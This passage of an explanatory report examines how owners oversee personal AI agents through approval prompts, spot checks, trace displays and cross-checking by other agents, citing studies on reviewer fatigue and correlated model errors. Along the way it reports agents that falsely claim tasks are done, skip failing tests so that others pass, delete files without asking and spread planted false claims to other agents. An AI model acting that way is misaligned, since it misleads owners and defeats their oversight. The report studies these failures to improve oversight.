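The 100-answer example also assumes that an owner with less to read will read it better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this assumption. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18. Another group saw only ten that a model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones. The second group still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first.

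A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. The comparison is rough because these people saw only the actions that their own rules required the assistant to ask about. Still, the results give no sign that people check more carefully when an agent asks less often.

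This result has two caveats. The people who decided on every action spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18, so they had little fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group that saw everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

A larger test did find that people refused less often later in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

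So attention fell, but about five in six testers missed the command even when fresh. At these rates, the owner in the 100-answer example who reads everything catches about 0.55 errors a day, and the one who reads the riskiest 20 answers catches about 0.7. Either way, more than four of the five daily errors are sent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making its classifier the default instead of manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% through. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. People may take more care over a message sent in their own name.

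### Doctors who approve replies to patients

The closest comparison to an owner approving an agent's answers is a study of 20 primary care doctors, which epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises. In a simulation, the doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these four, between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix the problem, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

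These doctors knew the subject, yet they caught 25% to 35% of the errors, a smaller share than the owner in the example who reads all 100. They had only 18 drafts to read, so fatigue can't explain much of that. Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

The results are slightly better for real drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded, so the clinicians seem to have avoided many of the worse drafts. But a few subtle faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failures to say that a patient needed more urgent care.

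Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the draft points to them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains this for legal drafting, where a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but has to redo the research to find a precedent the draft left out. If Ana's agent tells Ben the correct launch date but not that the board may still move it, Ana could read the reply twice and see nothing wrong.

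Seeing the agent's answer first can also distort the owner's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. An owner whose agent is usually right can come to trust it in the same way.

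Review can work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six doctors removed a procedure that the AI had invented, and the least experienced doctor left it in. That was a single error, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors catch such errors. In both tasks, the reviewers could probably compare the text with something definite, such as what somebody had said or done.

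### Gates that people switch off

An owner can also stop reading altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let this happen. The user's review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

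Automatic approval was therefore by far the more common problem, though uninformative prompts contribute to it by giving people a reason to stop reading them. One prompt was a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. "Send reply to Ben?" would be just as uninformative. The reports can't show how often approval gates fail, because people post about losing files but rarely about pressing "deny".

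Zhong and colleagues address this by letting the agent work on a staged copy. The user then reviews the combined changes once and decides whether to keep them. For a personal agent, the equivalent would be an outbox that the owner reads two or three times a day. That would work for a supplier's question that can wait a few hours, but not for one of DigitalMe's training sessions.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Most individual requests are harmless, and a user may reject a plan just to have the work done differently, so the gap reflects how engaged users are more than how accurately they judge.

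### Whether approving makes owners worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom had earlier opposed fully autonomous agents, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that keeping a person in charge is harder than it sounds. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer."

They argue that the user has two jobs, getting their own work done and judging each step the agent takes. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement, and people don't easily switch to careful thought when an unusual request arrives. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. If Ana stops opening the team's plan because her agent answers questions about it, she may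 one day approve an answer that gives an outdated date.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the training rewards whatever led a tired user to approve quickly, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries then make further quick approvals more likely.

Fatigue is better supported than lasting decline. For lasting decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from older kinds of automation, users' own reports and early studies, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the training loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

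They also answer two objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan that the person has to keep in mind. They partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, but they say that explanations can also be wrong and that no interface can fix the problems of a long session of approvals. Hossain and colleagues' results fit fairly well with the view that better explanations help but are not enough.

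Some of their remedies would suit an owner. The owner could write down an answer before seeing the agent's draft, which prevents the effect found in the radiologists but loses most of the time the agent saves. A program could plant a known error in the outbox, such as a false date in a message that it will never send, and prompt the owner to take a break after a miss. Another remedy is to give the review to somebody who doesn't benefit from approval, but this is hardly possible for a personal agent because the owner is the reviewer and usually wants the message sent.

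Usage data are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Full automatic approval rose from 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% after 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

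*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't step in much more often than less experienced users. How often users interrupt an agent also doesn't show how many of its mistakes they caught.

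Anthropic was less optimistic about approval in its August update. It reported that users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier engineering post, and suggested that many click through by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. In October the company announced that the classifier would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

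Stepping in is also harder with personal agents. A programmer can watch code appear and stop the agent halfway, but an owner can't stop an email once it goes out. Matt Robb couldn't have interrupted the sale because he didn't know it was happening.

### Mistakes that show in the draft

Approval works best when the draft contains everything the owner needs to spot a mistake. The owner can see the wrong address on a message to the wrong Carla, a home address in a reply to a stranger, or too low a price in an offer to sell a keyboard. They already know what they would allow, so they don't have to look anything up. If Muse had shown Robb the price, the pickup and the address before replying, he could probably have stopped the sale in seconds.

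Owners can miss even visible mistakes when they are thinking about something else. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to answer a message or write a post, then showed them an agent's version that contained sensitive information. In one scenario, the agent answered a mother's question about work with confidential company plans. Privacy came up only after people had compared the two versions. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would have been 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. Many chose based on tone or wording. Showing owners a warning such as "this reply tells your mother about an unannounced product" would probably catch more of these disclosures than showing only the reply.

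Errors in plausible facts are harder to catch because the draft looks the same whether the fact is right or wrong. Dan Shipper would have had to test R2C2's instructions for the read-only document before approving them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in which many said they check what AI tells them, for example against other online sources. Owners who do this for every draft repeat much of the agent's work, but without checking they are approving only the wording. False reports that a task is done are just as hard to spot in a draft.

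Approval can make an error that the owner misses more persuasive. A label such as "Approved by Ana" gives a claim the kind of official backing that made agents more likely to adopt a false claim in Xie and colleagues' tests.

Ana's old date falls between the two groups. Nothing in the draft shows that 14 March is wrong, but Ana moved the launch herself and would probably notice. If every owner's gate stopped 30% of wrong answers, about the rate the doctors managed, an error's reproduction number would fall from 1.2 to 0.84 and the error would die out. But gates further along the chain wouldn't work as well as Ana's, because she is the only owner in it who knows the date changed. Ben, asked to approve a message that gives 14 March, has only his agent's word for the date and no reason to object.

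## What owners catch when they check afterwards

An owner can let the agent send answers without approval, then choose how many to read afterwards, and when. By then the first recipient may already have acted on a wrong answer, so the check can only limit the damage and stop the agent from repeating the error.

### Seventy-two eggs and one wrong date

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire had 72 eggs delivered to his house. He had given his AI agent a photo of a shopping list, and the agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. When Smith demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that his list had no such line (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*).

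An owner can notice 72 eggs without auditing the agent. According to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself, so he apparently missed the mistake on the screen. If the agent had added one carton instead of four, he might have put it in the fridge without questioning it.

Smith called this the first time he had experienced a real-world consequence of a hallucination, but he could only count the ones he had noticed. When Ana's agent gave Ben the wrong launch date, nothing alerted Ana to the mistake.

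### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared visible errors with silent ones. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described accepting plausible output without examining it. Some did so deliberately when the work didn't matter much. Others realised they had done so only when something went wrong, such as when one person's AI cited an article that did not exist.

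The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that caused the automatic tests to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

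Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Another program should have given each machine's current status but kept the first reading instead of the latest, a defect much like Ana's January note. Only four of 12 participants fixed it, even though they had the requirements in front of them.

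Laziness explains few of the 43 misses, since only six came from people who did nothing beyond the required tests. In 23, people ran only generic extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant. In the other four, they recognised the problem but failed to fix it.

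Rereading a reply or asking the agent "are you sure?" is a generic check. To catch an outdated date, Ana would have to compare it with the team's plan, and she would first need to suspect that it could be outdated.

People who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

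Halfway through, participants saw which of their first three solutions were right. Their confidence hardly changed, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% before this feedback to 51% after it. Practice may account for part of the gain.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the pattern holds for personal agents, Smith may read the first shopping order after a visible failure closely but skim the second.

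### Reading the record of what the agent did

Owners who see only an agent's answer can't tell how the agent reached it, so showing them the trace as well might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

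In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They could see the agent's plan, a description of every step, summaries and screenshots, and could take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

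The missed errors were small. In the pizza task, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two of them, and the participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway.

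Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed odd. In the second study, people returned to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, this time using one of three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display gave a short justification for the answer, linked to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

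Participants correctly judged 39% of the faulty answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The three displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that they did badly with the flowchart because they often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

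A reasonable process can still give a wrong answer if one step goes wrong. A flowchart of Ana's agent would show a sensible process in which it received a question about the launch, searched its memory, found a note with a date and replied.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary record for four and the new display for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The table gives the results, with answer counts calculated from the published percentages.

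| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display therefore caught no more errors than the old one. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

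People were probably faster because the links took them to the relevant part of a long record. But the ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it was met. The links led to what the agent had relied on, which would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may also have raised participants' confidence. Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

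The study had so few participants that the true gain in speed could be zero, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so owners may catch fewer errors than these participants did.

A record of the agent's steps also leaves out what the agent never looked at. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The trace of Ana's agent would show the January note but not the plan it hadn't opened. The list of assumptions, which participants praised, would help more. If it included "Assumes the date has not changed since January", Ana would know what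 to check.

### The failures people remember

Past trouble seems the obvious guide to what an owner who checks only some answers should look for. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI and agents. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts about agents that had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted the 6,623 incidents in these posts into 23 categories and seven groups, a taxonomy they call MANDATE.

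| Group of failures | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running after it has stopped making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves one plan and the agent follows another |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent cites a source that does not support its claim |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent deletes files without asking |
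| Poor social judgement | 6.8% | The agent sounds more certain than its evidence allows |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and reservations |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | The agent skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

These shares describe what people noticed and chose to post about, mostly in communities where programming is the main use. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each one is. They also excluded failures that came simply from lack of ability, so a wrong date might not count unless the agent also misreported its source or overstated its certainty.

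They then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, first asking each to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure that fit the taxonomy, and the answers covered 14 of its 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. This time, every category was recognised by at least one person. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered or apologised too much, 13 said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

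An owner who thinks their agent "hasn't let me down yet" may have forgotten the times it did. Going through a written list of failures would probably help the owner remember more of them, but not any they missed at the time. Only one of 14 people said an agent of theirs had exposed private information. Such exposure may be rare, or the people whose agents did it may never have found out.

Participants generally expected the categories of failure they rated more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing security controls and taking important steps without permission were among the categories they rated both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measured catch rates, and people may judge a failure more serious because it is hidden. Participants who had experienced a failure tended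 to rate it as less serious and easier to notice.

Because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, Mittal and colleagues recommend that the system provide evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's summary. One participant already reviews the changes to files before accepting them. For a personal agent, an ordinary program could retrieve the sent message from the mail server and show it beside the passage the agent used, with the date of each.

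### Twenty answers out of 158

Even with good evidence, few owners will review every answer. Suppose that 16 of the 158 answers from DigitalMe's training session were bad, and the presenter later checks 20 at random. The chance that the first answer checked is good is 142/158, the chance that the second is also good is 141/157, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about a 10% chance that the presenter would find nothing wrong, even though about a tenth of the answers were bad.

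On average, the sample would include two of the bad answers and leave 14 unread. A spot check like this can reveal that an agent has a problem, but it leaves most of the bad answers uncorrected unless the owner looks for the rest. Those are easier to find if the bad answers share a cause, such as one outdated note.

Rare errors are much harder to find. If a share p of a large set of answers is bad, the chance that n random checks find none is:

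(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's answers are bad, the chance that all 20 answers an owner checks are good is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An owner who reads 20 good answers has therefore learned very little about whether the agent makes one mistake in a hundred.

An owner has to check many answers to show that an agent's error rate is low. If an owner reads 60 answers and finds no error, the true rate could still be near 5%, because an agent with that rate would get all 60 right about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). After n checks without an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, an owner needs about 300 checks without an error. At 230 seconds each, the average time it took to catch a wrong answer with the new display, those checks would take about 19 hours.

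These figures assume that the owner recognises every bad answer in the sample. If the owner recognises only 40% of them, roughly the rate at which the programmers caught silent defects, the chance of finding nothing wrong in 20 of DigitalMe's 158 answers rises from 10% to about 43%. At that rate, 60 checks without a detected error would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

As with approvals, an owner may find more errors by reading fewer answers more carefully, especially risky ones such as those based on old notes. But the error rate among risky answers is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest, so the owner should still check some answers at random.

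### Errors that a sample of sent answers can't show

Ana might pick the message to Ben for a spot check, see the date 14 March and correct her agent's note that evening. She still wouldn't know that Ben's agent had paid a deposit or sent the date to Carla's and Dev's agents, because her sample contains only what her own agent wrote. A recipient can also misunderstand a correct answer, and then Ana would find nothing wrong. To learn about either problem, she would have to ask some recipients how they had used the answer.

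An owner also can't catch a mistake she would make herself. Dan Shipper of Every said he "would have just asked R2C2", his own agent, about the read-only document. If he reviewed the answer the same way, R2C2 would be checking its own work and could easily repeat a mistake. He could instead set the document to read-only and have somebody else try to edit it.

Few answers are that easy to test. Suppose Austin, the head of growth, misunderstands which customers count towards revenue and has taught his agent, Montaigne, the same mistake. He could check every revenue figure Montaigne gives out and find nothing wrong. Someone in finance might spot the mistake in the first figure, but only if they see it.

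### Questions that colleagues ask in public

Every has a rule that makes this more likely. Only an agent's owner may talk to it in private, and colleagues may question it only in a channel or group conversation that the owner can see. Willie Williams explains the rule mainly as a security measure, since colleagues who could message R2C2 privately might get information that Shipper had not meant to share.

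The rule also exposes errors, because the owner and everyone else in the channel can see who asked, what they wanted and what the agent replied. Several readers can catch more errors than the owner alone, even if each knows less. In a hypothetical case, an owner reads a third of the agent's answers and recognises 40% of the errors in them, which catches 13% of all errors. Ten colleagues also read a third each but recognise only 10% of the errors they see. If they read and judge independently, together they will catch about 29% of all errors. The advantage shrinks if they all read the same popular threads or believe the same outdated fact.

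Even under the rule, a channel may show the answer without the note it was based on, and the owner's conversations with the agent, where a mistake may have begun, stay private. Gell also mentions a sharing code that people must exchange before one can message the other's agent directly, which suggests that people can ask some questions privately. When an agent emails a supplier, there is no channel where colleagues might see the message and object.

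The bigger problem is that people don't read everything they can see. Gell praises R2C2 because it can hold any number of conversations at once, but Shipper can't follow them all. If he had to, the agent would save him much less time. The agents also tend to post when they have nothing useful to add, so everyone has more messages to skip.

Public answers can also make people trust an agent more than they should. Williams learned which questions Montaigne could handle by watching the growth team use it, which Shipper calls a "tacit transmission of trust". But if Montaigne posts a false figure and nobody objects, onlookers may assume that Austin has seen it and agrees, when he may not have seen it at all. Every's podcast gives no count of the errors people have caught by reading an agent's public answers.

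A company with such a rule could add a small spot check. Each day, a program could pick ten of an agent's public answers at random, show the owner each one beside its source, and mark in the channel which ones the owner had confirmed. Colleagues could then distinguish answers Austin had checked from those nobody had challenged.

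## Whether other agents correct an error or repeat it

Austin's colleagues at Every don't have time to read everything his agent Montaigne posts, but their agents could. An agent that reads a wrong figure could object before anybody uses it, or it could accept the figure and repeat it, in which case the next reader would find two agents in agreement.

### Five checkers and one old note

Suppose five agents each check whether Ana's launch is still in March, and the majority decides. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

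10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five agents are right. A majority vote of five mediocre checkers is therefore fairly reliable, and a vote of nine would be right 98% of the time.

If all five instead look up the date in the same January note, or run on a model that misreads the plan in the same way, they will all be right or all be wrong. The majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as one agent, and adding fifty more agents with the same note would not change that.

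Someone who sees only that five agents agree can't tell whether they are independent or share a note. When five independent agents all agree, they are wrong only about once in a thousand times, but five that share a note always agree and are wrong one time in five.

When several agents repeat the same answer, it can look like independent confirmation. Suppose Carla thinks March and April are equally likely before she asks anyone. If an agent that is right 80% of the time answers March, she should be 80% sure. Two more independent agents that are equally reliable and give the same answer should make her 98% sure. If those two got the date from the first agent, she should still be only 80% sure, but she sees three matching messages in both cases. Her agent has the same problem, because its context contains the same three messages either way.

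An agent can mistake its own words for another agent's. In one test that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent named Flux read its own Discord messages as posts by a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash, the agent that had earlier disabled its own email, worked out what was happening but did nothing. Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

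*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of false consensus. "Monoculture collapse" happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, even if they never exchange a message. "Conformity bias" happens when agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Using different models or sources may help with monoculture collapse. To counter conformity bias, each agent could commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's.

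### How often different models make the same mistake

Owners who choose their own agents will often end up with different models, but recent measurements suggest that this gives the agents only limited independence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On some tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so better models may not be better at checking each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

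Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent above 2.6 votes.

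The table adds Kohli's results on three other tests and the vote on Colombian law. The last column is Kohli's estimate of how often the majority would have been right if the models' errors had been independent.

| Test | Models voting | Majority right | Best single model right | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
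| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | – |

Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been marked. On the first test, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the majority vote did 4.5 points better than a model picked at random. That gain is worthwhile, but voting among independent models would have added 26 points.

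With a correlation of 0.39, the five checkers of Ana's date would, roughly, be right or wrong together on 39% of questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority would then be right about 89% of the time, instead of 94%.

Some of the "errors" in the first test may be reasonable readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same developer than for other pairs, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on these tasks, though this treats people as interchangeable.

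*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar gap in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, but given the finding about accurate models, there is no particular reason to expect newer models' errors to be less correlated.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. When no model has the right answer, neither voting nor picking the best model for each question can produce it. However, Chen found that answers from different models of similar quality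 beat repeated answers from one model.

It is easy to pay too much for that value. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, both would accept 8%. If an owner replaced one checker with a less similar model that accepted 40% of false claims, both would still accept 8% even if their errors were uncorrelated.

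In the researchers' own tests of 15 open models, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. The researchers also compared pairs from the same and different model families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Mixing families lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate second checker would probably help more than one that is merely from a different family.

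All these tests used questions that the models could answer from general knowledge or from the text they were given. No model learned Ana's launch date in training. If Ben's agent runs on Claude and Carla's on Gemini, but both get the date only from Ana's agent, using different models doesn't help them catch a wrong date. The difference matters more when both agents can open the plan, because it then affects whether they misread the plan in the same way.

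### Six agents that read each other's answers

Discussion could do better than a vote, because an agent that made a mistake can see a better answer and change its own, but it could also do worse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested this with six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds, and each agent could read its neighbours' answers from the previous round. Most of the questions came from a set designed to draw out common misconceptions.

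Jamshidi models the chance that one agent adopts a claim from another as:

P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

Here c is the sender's confidence, D is how far the two agents' answers differ in meaning, and S is the sender's influence due to its place in the network. The βs are weights, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the weights are 3 for confidence and 2 for disagreement, D is 0.8, and S is 0. If the sender's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of adoption rises from about 48% to 75%.

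This formula has no term for whether the claim is true. Truth can matter only indirectly, if a recipient has a different answer of its own or if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Ben's agent had no date of its own to compare with Ana's, and Ana's agent had no reason to sound unsure.

When nobody planted false claims, the agents made few of them, and discussion either didn't change the number or slightly reduced it. When one agent introduced false claims in the first round, the share of all the agents' claims that were false rose from 8.2% in round one to 14.6% in round five. The increase was largest, from 8.9% to 16.4%, when Jamshidi biased the verifier, the program that checks claims, towards accepting false ones.

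The proposed defence gives less weight to agents that recently made false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and shuts out any agent whose rate of false claims exceeds a limit. In the main comparison, it cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and the estimated reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. Outside verification had the largest effect on its own, cutting the share to 8.9%. A stricter limit cut the share further, to 6.1%, but shut out about two of the six agents on average.

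The defence depends on an accurate verifier. When Jamshidi made 30% of the verdicts wrong at random, the share of false claims was 11.9%, so the defence no longer helped. Wrong verdicts do extra damage because the defence also uses them to decide which agents to trust.

Mixing models did not help in this test either. Without the defence, the mixed team made false claims at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 8.8% for six copies of DeepSeek and 14.8% for six copies of GPT-5.3. The mixed team did slightly worse than the average of the three single-model teams.

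These figures are rough. The paper's tables are inconsistent in places; for example, the rate without planted claims appears as both 1.8% and 0.6%. The paper also calculates the reproduction number from the adoption formula instead of counting the agents that took up each claim. The direction of the results is still plausible and fits Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which teams without a check that could block messages passed along most planted claims.

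### A false accusation among 100 agents

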